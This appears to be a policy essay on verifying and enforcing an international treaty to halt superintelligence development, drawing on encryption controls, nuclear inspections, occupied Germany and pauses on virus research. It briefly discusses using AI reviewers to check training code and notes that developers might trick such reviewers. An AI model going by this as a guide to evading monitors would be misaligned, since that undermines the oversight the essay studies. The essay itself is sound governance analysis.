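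The ruling never became binding because the court withdrew the opinion in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to its order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). Before that panel could do so, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export any encryption product to private users abroad, and retail products to foreign governments as well. According to the Federal Register (2002), the government still reviewed some mass-market products for 30 days before export.

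The courts put pressure on the government, but the market probably mattered more. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so customers turned away by American companies could usually buy elsewhere. The controls still kept strong encryption from many ordinary foreign users for several years. They are an imperfect test of a treaty, because the United States imposed the strictest ones on its own. A treaty binding every important supplier would have removed much of the foreign competition, but people could still have copied the program from a book.

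### Why the born-secret rule lasted longer

The Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rule for nuclear weapon information, often called "born secret" because it applies as soon as the information exists, has been in force for 80 years, but it has not kept every secret. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. About three years later they had a plutonium design that the laboratory thought would work. In 1979 the government dropped its case against the magazine *The Progressive* over information about the hydrogen bomb after a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information.

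The rule outlived these failures largely because a bomb design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas a copy of PGP worked at once on a home computer. In addition, nearly everyone who needed weapon designs professionally worked for the government or its contractors and had accepted secrecy as a condition of the job. No industry was losing customers because of the rule. The government released much of the science of nuclear power in the 1950s, because a civilian market did seem likely there.

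An AI method also needs hardware before it can do harm, but millions of suitable chips are already in use, and AI research has traditionally been much more open than weapons design. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation based partly on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane explains that researchers normally publish their code and trained models so that others can check and extend the work. In February 2019 OpenAI broke with this practice by withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Shevlane recounts that an undergraduate reproduced the model before OpenAI released the full version that November. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods, so a secrecy rule would have more to protect than in 2019.

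In the United States, such a rule would face the same constitutional objection as the encryption licences. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That would be difficult for most training methods, because the harm would come only after someone used them to build a dangerous model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

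A treaty would not free the United States from constitutional limits on banning publication, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. China's courts place no comparable restraint on its leaders. The United States might therefore be less able than China to enforce a ban on publishing, although it could still restrict researchers' experiments and the chips they use.

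### How much computing a new method takes

If new methods required large experiments, inspectors could find the research by finding the chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 innovations that developers had used to train Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models on which these two were based. All 36 concerned pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each one he went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the computing in the reported experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware. These are some of his results, with speeds converted to H100s:

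| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into reusable pieces | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.02 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Lets a model relate all parts of a text to one another | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up the transformer by moving less data within each chip | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.5 |

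A single H100, which can perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day, could repeat the original transformer experiments in little more than a day. Barnett found that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Limiting them to the total computing used to train GPT-2 would have had a similar effect. The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight.

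The estimate leaves out failed attempts, earlier research and many later tests at larger scale, because papers report experiments that worked. Barnett could not include secret methods at companies such as OpenAI, and he did not study reinforcement learning or other later stages of training. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use fewer, and many could probably have done so.

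The experiments are also growing. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of computing, the total used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is as much computing as the smallest training run that the draft treaty would prohibit, though researchers could spread it over many smaller runs.

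*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small experiments may not reveal which methods matter. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested made a small model only about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer.

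Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. They extended the trend and estimated a 77-fold advantage at the scale of leading models in 2017 and about a 350-fold advantage at the scale of 2023. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. The transformer and this rule together accounted for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

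Those large figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold improvement, well short of 22,000-fold. They did not test better data or cover the reasoning models that companies have developed since.

The transformer illustrates both findings. Its inventors used very little computing, but most of its benefit appeared at a scale they never tried. Inspectors would probably miss the invention of a similar method but would have a better chance of catching the large run that confirmed its value. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computing could therefore slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use. Barnett doubts that such limits alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

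A state cheating on the agreement could do much of the research without a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues predicted the transformer's advantage at large scale by measuring how it grew among tiny models. Such predictions are risky, since engineers report that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones. Still, a state could develop many promising methods in a small hidden laboratory and put off the large tests until it left the agreement.

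Scarce hardware may also encourage efficient methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama 3.1 model that took 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips but performed no better. The comparison is only partial evidence that restrictions fail, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, some people doubt it, and the company's chief executive said that export bans on advanced chips were a real problem.

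### Scher's 28 ways to check

Because much of this research can escape a count of chips, Scher looked for other ways to verify a ban. He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, according to what each would monitor or protect:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automatic code review, approval of research plans and papers, checks on the use of chip-design software |
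| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring what people ask AI models to do |
| The spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms and data, limits on models able to do AI research |

Five of the 28 would not detect anything themselves. For example, leaders could publicly order their officials to report violations, as the CIA director did in 1973 when he told employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

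Scher lists whistleblower schemes first among ways to detect secret projects. They would collect testimony and documents from project staff and others who noticed something, such as suppliers. His model is the American securities regulator, which pays informants from the penalties it collects. A government running a secret project would pay no penalties, so other states would have to fund the rewards. They would also have to protect the informants. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

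Reviewing training code would help catch developers who do forbidden research in a small hidden laboratory and use the results in a large declared data centre. Owners of declared chips would submit all their training code, and inspectors, or an AI system acting for them, would look for signs of forbidden research, namely methods not publicly known when the halt began. Automatic tools already search code for bugs and security flaws, but no arms control agreement offers a close precedent. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips ran the submitted code, and a developer might trick the AI reviewer. The review would also miss any training run on hidden chips.

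Some improvements might be only better settings for an existing method. Gundlach and colleagues cite research in which an old training procedure nearly matched its replacement once someone found the right settings. A secret discovery of that kind could appear in the code as a few changed numbers.

Resident auditors would work full time inside selected AI organisations, where they could read records and observe the research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but inspectors can miss serious problems even in equipment they can examine. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, although inspectors had been on site for years. Forbidden ideas would be much harder to detect than physical damage, and auditors from a rival country might learn commercial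 or military secrets while looking for them.

Inspectors would ask researchers and officials what they had worked on since the halt began, then compare the answers with one another and with records. Such interviews are better at exposing contradictions than at proving that no banned research is happening. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, but candid answers can be hard to get. In 2002 the UN Security Council demanded private interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists, but many of them insisted on having a witness or a tape recorder present. Those who said that Iraq had no banned weapons were right, but they did not persuade the US government.

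Scher expects the law itself to discourage most people, because researchers would fear prison and disgrace, and investors would withdraw. He guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level if enforcement were credible. This guess is probably less reliable for a secret government project, whose staff would have the state's protection and money.

Requiring approval before publication would add to the risk of political repression that Scher warns about, because officials could block work that embarrassed them. Even when officials are honest, the requirement can discourage legitimate research. The Ninth Circuit judges found evidence that some people in cryptography were already censoring themselves for fear of harming future licence applications.

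### Restrictions on data

A halt that controlled chips and algorithms would still leave developers free to improve their training data. Better selection of text can save a good deal of computing. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older collections of web text differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while the makers of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. The paper also cites a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

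States could do little to withdraw public text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At roughly four bytes each, they take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. Many organisations already have similar collections. A treaty could instead require developers to use an approved collection for any monitored training run. This would stop them from benefiting from better data selection, but it would also prevent useful updates, and states would have to agree on what the collection contains.

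Checking compliance with the rule would mean proving which data went into a model. In 2023 Dami Choi and colleagues proposed that a developer hand over its data, code and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training and test whether each copy was unusually good at predicting text it was supposed to have just seen. Scher thinks such methods need more research before anyone could rely on them.

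Synthetic data would be harder to control because AI models could generate it during a halt that allowed inference. A rule could limit its share of the training data, the subjects it covered, or the models used to make it. Inspectors might look for it with software that detects AI-written text, but such software makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of 15 trillion human-written tokens, inspectors would have 150 billion false positives to resolve. A complete ban would also be impractical for recent web text, because so much of it already comes from AI.

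Companies increasingly train models in environments, which are programs that set a task and automatically score the attempt. A coding environment might give a model faulty software to repair, then run tests to see whether the repair worked. States could require developers to register the environments they use in large training runs and forbid those that train models to do AI research. Inspectors could read the environments' code along with the rest of the training code. Deciding which environments to forbid would be harder, because software companies write automatic tests for ordinary reasons, and a developer can turn a program and its tests into an environment with little extra work.

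## Rewards for joining and penalties for cheating

Detection deters cheating only if other states respond, by penalising the violator or withdrawing something it values. Germany after 1945 and Iraq after 1991 gave up research under penalties without rewards, both after losing a war.

### Occupied Germany

The Allies feared German science as well as German industry. Edelstein (1948), in *Science as Reparations*, notes that Germans had won about a third of the Nobel prizes in the natural sciences since 1901, and that Germany had pioneered both nuclear fission and the V-2 rocket. On 29 April 1946 the four occupying powers adopted Law No. 25, the Allied Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946). It covered universities, institutes and company laboratories, and divided their work by field:

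| Rule | Research |
|---|---|
| Banned | Applied nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets and jet engines, ship design, radar, remote control of vehicles and missiles, electronic coding, and listed chemicals |
| Allowed with written permission | Applied work on radio and television, electron tubes, industrial explosives, ball bearings, synthetic oil and rubber, and radioactivity outside medicine |
| Allowed after written notice | Fundamental research in the banned fields, and applied research in fields on neither list |

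The law also banned fundamental research that was mainly military, or that needed installations large or unusual enough to be valuable for applied military research. Officials could therefore forbid a large machine without proving that its owner had a military purpose. Limits on large AI training runs would work similarly.

Every laboratory needed authorisation. The Allied Control Council required a technical report every four months, with enough data for an expert to check the results, and a list of each problem under study, its possible uses, its cost and the person in charge. Laboratories also had to describe their work in plain language in a yearly report and register their scientists and technicians. Courts could sentence violators to prison or, in serious cases, to death. Past work on weapons was not in itself a reason to dismiss a scientist.

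Many laboratories filed the required paperwork. CIA's *Research Establishments* records a complete set of reports from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. But the occupying powers were losing interest in the original aim. Edelstein describes the western Allies and the Soviet Union competing to recruit German scientists, often after only a casual look at their Nazi past. The Soviet authorities reportedly gave scientists who stayed in their zone generous money and equipment.

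The Allies kept their powers over research related to disarmament when West Germany gained its own government in 1949 (occupation terms, Federal Register, 1949), but they enforced the research restrictions unevenly. Zachmann (2015), in *Peaceful atoms in agriculture and food*, found that British officials let an institute in Göttingen distribute radioactive isotopes from 1949, although the rules generally prohibited access to radioactive material. The American Marshall Plan even funded some research that was illegal without special authorisation.

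The Allies were stricter about fission. According to the American Institute of Physics, they allowed no fission research until 1955, despite a long campaign by the physicist Werner Heisenberg. They lifted the remaining bans that year, when West Germany became sovereign, and research centres built around nuclear reactors soon followed (Ritter, *Big Science in Germany*).

The ban on fission research in occupied Germany lasted about nine years. It ended because the western Allies had come to want West Germany as an ally. In the agreements that brought it into NATO, West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and this promise partly replaced the ban.

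### Iraq after the Gulf War

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to give up nuclear weapons, the material for them and any related research facilities. In August, after Iraq had hidden equipment from inspectors, the council ordered it to halt all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. A UN embargo on most of Iraq's trade would continue until Iraq complied.

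Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needed documents as well as equipment, because equipment alone could not show how far Iraq had got in designing a bomb. In September 1991 Iraqi officials detained a team in a car park for three days because it refused to hand over records it had found. The team eventually left with the records, according to the IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998*. The next month Iraq admitted that its Al Atheer site, supposedly a centre for producing materials, also served the weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

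Inspectors still missed a good deal. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a farm where, the IAEA reported, more than a hundred trunks and boxes held documents and other material from the programmes. Iraq also disclosed a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under international safeguards. Iraq had not diverted any of the fuel, but inspectors had failed to uncover the plan in four years of inspections.

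Iraq reported in *Iraq Implements Its Previous Nuclear Programme-Related Obligations* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent 40 teams with 634 inspectors, who carried out 560 inspections between May 1991 and December 1998. The IAEA (2003) later repeated its 1997 conclusion that Iraq seemed to have no physical means left to produce useful amounts of bomb material.

Inspectors could not remove what Iraqi scientists knew. In its chapter *Nuclear*, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, quotes Saddam Hussein as saying he wanted to keep the nuclear scientists together so that their skills would be available when needed. Those skills were of little use without equipment, and the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had become steadily less able to restart it.

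The restrictions were expensive to sustain. From 1996 the UN set aside 0.8 percent of Iraq's permitted oil revenue for weapons inspections of all kinds, or roughly $500 million on total sales of about $64 billion. The embargo cost much more. It lasted nearly 13 years and impoverished ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in the weapons programme. In December 1998 the inspectors withdrew because they expected military action, according to a statement published by the Acronym Institute. American and British aircraft then bombed Iraq for four days, and inspectors did not return until November 2002.

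By then Iraq's earlier deception had made its truthful denials hard to believe. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* listed gaps in what inspectors knew, especially about how close Iraq had come to a bomb, and expressed suspicion that Iraq still wanted one. So coercion had ended the research, but the United States was not convinced that it had.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

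Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Under this treaty, most states agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to research and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and calls on members to share the technology. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep their weapons because they tested a bomb before 1967, but Article VI commits all members, including these five, to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament.

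The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, if one counts North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

Most countries gained more from such an unequal treaty than they gave up. They had no realistic prospect of building a bomb soon, but their neighbours might build one. The five would not have joined a treaty that disarmed them at once, so the likely alternative was a world with more nuclear powers. Rosenthal and Stern, in an excerpt published by AI Safety Fundamentals, point out that NATO members and Japan had less reason to want their own weapons because American alliances protected them. The treaty also forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor it there, so staying out could make a civilian programme harder to build.

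Pressure also helped. In the 1970s South Korea was secretly working toward a nuclear bomb and planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to reconsider its military and economic support. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the purchase the next year. The threat worked because South Korea depended on American protection.

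In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 20 countries would have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. In 2023 nine countries had them, and only three of those had acquired them after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The treaty's effect is uncertain, because states that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason not to join.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following year but then suspended the withdrawal. In 1994 the United States offered it fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.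 North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions for a nuclear test only then, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

A reward also has to be believable. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, partly in return for assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. The Iran deal had a related weakness, because the United States could withdraw sanctions relief after Iran had kept most of its promises. Arms Control Law's *The United States’ “Withdrawal” from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) explains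 that Iran carried out most of them early, in exchange for relief that was supposed to last for years.

Many states think the five nuclear powers have broken the treaty's other promise, the commitment to disarmament in Article VI. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as begin them. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has joined. Stuart Casey-Maslen, a lawyer then working for a campaign behind the ban, argued on the blog Arms Control Law that those 122 states were honouring Article VI and the five were not. The nuclear powers reply that they have dismantled most of their Cold War arsenals and that further cuts depend on security conditions.

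The treatment of India caused a different grievance. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India even though it had tested weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had given up the bomb for access to civilian technology saw India get that access and keep its weapons.

### Penalties in the draft AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that needs stricter enforcement than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its aim is stricter. The treaty can have done some good even with four nuclear powers outside it, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

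They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Their enforcement measures become more severe if earlier ones fail:

1. Members control exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment, mainly to keep them from states outside the treaty.
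2. If a state still appears to be working toward superintelligence, they use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans.
3. As a last resort, they disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues compare the last step with past interventions against weapons programmes, such as the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges with a computer virus and Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007. The draft calls such measures "Protective Actions" and provides a process for settling disputes that is meant to make them unnecessary.

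A state could not escape the restrictions by refusing to join. Under Article I, only members could own or operate chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and each member would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop such work in other countries. For non-members, the treaty would be closer to an imposed restriction like Law No. 25 than to a voluntary bargain. This would discourage states from staying out, but governments that join mainly to avoid punishment may comply only where inspectors can check.

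### Sharing the benefits of AI

The draft also offers rewards. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country without large data centres could, for example, run approved models on another member's chips. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, an AI policy lawyer, proposed a related plan in Lawfare called "Chips for Peace". Under it, the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

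How a reward affects cheating depends on whether the giver can withdraw it. With the starting values in the compliance model, a state needed to face a 0.50 chance of detection to be deterred from cheating. If it also receives benefits worth 10 that end when the other side catches it cheating, the required chance falls to 40/90, or about 0.44, just as it would if the penalty rose by 10. If the state could keep the benefits after being caught, the required chance would still be 0.50. Such a reward could persuade a state to join but would not help deter it from cheating.

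This favours remote access over gifts. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, but nobody can reliably recall a downloaded model, and retrieving chips from an unwilling government could take force. Recipients may also use gifts in ways the supplier did not intend. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

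Remote access makes recipients dependent on the countries that host the models. A hospital system that relied on models in American or Chinese data centres could lose service in a quarrel with those governments, even one unrelated to the treaty. Having several suppliers, or an international body that could cut off service only for a proven violation, would make the offer more attractive. The Montreal Protocol's fund is an encouraging precedent, but it paid poorer countries to adopt substitutes, while an AI treaty would ask some of them to give up hopes of building a leading AI industry.

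The terms would be less unequal than those of the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same limits on training as everyone else. They would still control the governing council at first, and their companies would own most of the best existing models. Other states might accept this for a few years but resent it if the halt lasted for decades.

### Punishing the strongest states

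One objection is that these penalties work only on weak states. The Security Council could punish Iraq because no permanent member was willing to veto the ceasefire terms. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China could each block collective decisions, so neither could expect the council to authorise action against it. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, the other parties protested but imposed no serious penalty.

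The usual reply is that great powers restrain each other by threatening to respond in kind. If China secretly resumed forbidden research, the United States could resume its own without anyone's permission. This threat is believable, but carrying it out only returns both sides to an open race. In the compliance model, an open race is the case with no penalty, which required a 0.80 chance of detection instead of 0.50.

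Great powers can also impose economic costs on each other. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China restricted exports of rare-earth materials that American manufacturers needed. The following month both governments agreed to cut their tariffs sharply. But that dispute was about trade, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might tolerate much greater losses.

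The record of arms control between great powers is mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States made further arms agreements conditional on the radar's removal, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. But when the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

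Even the successful case took six years, but a state with 100,000 hidden chips could finish a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in about five months. So penalties between the strongest states would have to begin much sooner than they usually have, or inspectors would have to find the chips before the run started.

### The risk of war

Quick and severe penalties raise the second objection, that threats against a suspected project could start a war. The clearest evidence is the invasion of Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Evidence about an AI project could be at least as ambiguous, because a data centre that serves customers can look much like one that trains a forbidden model.

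Attacks on nuclear programmes have had varied results. Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt its reactor after Israel bombed it in 2007. Iraq did not immediately retaliate when Israel attacked one of its reactors in 1981, but some historians think the attack led Saddam Hussein to put more money into secret uranium enrichment. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war that killed about a thousand people, most of them in Iran. Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was.

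None of these targets had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Attacking a Chinese or American data centre today would be far more dangerous. The threat of force is therefore most believable against countries that are also easier to stop by withholding chips.

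Scher and colleagues answer that a race without a treaty could also lead to war, because a government might strike first if it feared that a rival was about to gain overwhelming power. A treaty at least provides inspections that an innocent state could use to clear itself. Inspections may not be enough, however. In early 2003 inspectors were back in Iraq and reporting no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. The Security Council had not authorised the war, so a rule requiring collective approval would have forbidden the invasion but not prevented it.

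No state has attacked another to stop an AI project, so the evidence for and against using force comes from nuclear programmes. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys machines that take years to replace, but bombing a data centre might not eliminate a finished AI model, because its developers could already have copied it elsewhere. A government that relied on force would therefore have to act before the model finished training, when it would know least about what the model could do.

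## How long a halt lasts

A halt can end even if nobody breaks it. Reviewers may decide that the work is safe enough to resume, money or rivalry may make the parties unwilling to keep holding back, the technology may become so easy that the limits no longer matter, or a party may withdraw. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA experiments after agreeing on precautions, and the Allies let West Germany return to nuclear research once they wanted it as an ally. Research on dangerous viruses has stopped and restarted several times since 2012.

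### Pauses in research on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Biologists call such experiments gain-of-function research because they give a microbe a new or stronger ability. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Critics feared that a laboratory accident would occur or that someone would copy the work.

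On 20 January 2012, a group of 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted about a year while governments reviewed their rules. Meanwhile, an American advisory board that had wanted to keep the details of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's studies secret changed its mind, and journals published both. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled the conditions for the work. Laboratories with American funding had to wait for new guidelines, which came the next month.

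The US funding pause of October 2014 followed accidents in government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. It covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Scientists could still test natural strains. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said that 21 projects were under way when the pause began and that ten later received exemptions. When the government lifted the pause in December 2017, it added a review for grants of this kind, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). By early 2019 the reviewers had approved new projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

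Both pauses ended once officials had a procedure for reviewing the experiments, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. The dispute therefore continued, and intensified after the COVID-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asked for a detailed policy within 120 days. Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update*. In June it ended support for projects in countries that the government distrusted or whose oversight the government considered inadequate, and suspended the remaining projects, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

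The detailed policy took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for work with a substantial risk of producing any of seven results that could seriously harm society. These include helping a microbe spread, evade immunity or resist treatment, and reviving an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. An independent body will review borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

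It is too early to tell whether the policy has reduced the danger, but it has already stopped some research. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the wording could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

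Earlier American rules applied to a limited list of microbes, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the ban and welcomes the move away from a list because no list could anticipate everything biologists might try. However, the change makes it harder for scientists to know in advance what is forbidden.

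The ban has no end date, but under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension of borderline projects will end once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance (until mid-November 2026), but another gives them 180 (until mid-January 2027).

The ban may not last either. It is a presidential policy, so a later president could replace it. It replaces a 2024 policy, which had replaced rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The ban also covers only institutions that want federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping all privately funded work would require a new law.

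### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1979 an ethics board advising the US government proposed that scientists not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At about 14 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body, and after that an embryo normally cannot split into twins. Without any treaty, at least a dozen countries adopted the limit in law, and scientists elsewhere followed it as a guideline.

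For decades the 14-day rule did not limit experiments in practice, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge, England, and New York reached 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments to comply. Other scientists immediately called for a review of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped forbidding longer experiments and recommended judging them case by case. Britain's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit in November 2024, but only Parliament can change the law.

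The limit therefore lasted 37 years before anyone could realistically break it, and its main professional guideline changed within the next five years. Laws have changed more slowly because a legislature has to act. AI companies passed the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on training runs several years ago, so pressure to raise it would begin on the treaty's first day.

### How a fixed compute limit erodes

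Even if nobody raises a limit on training compute, it becomes looser as methods improve. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t years, a run at the limit L produces a model as capable as one that would need L × g<sup>t</sup> with today's methods. The limit therefore allows a model equivalent to a present-day run of size X after

t = ln(X/L) / ln(g) years

For a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about the size of Grok 4's, X/L is 500. The answer then depends only on g, which researchers have estimated in several ways.

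Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of roughly 3-fold a year (1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about 4-fold a year.

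| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until the limit allows a Grok 4 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumed slow case | 15 |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 12 |
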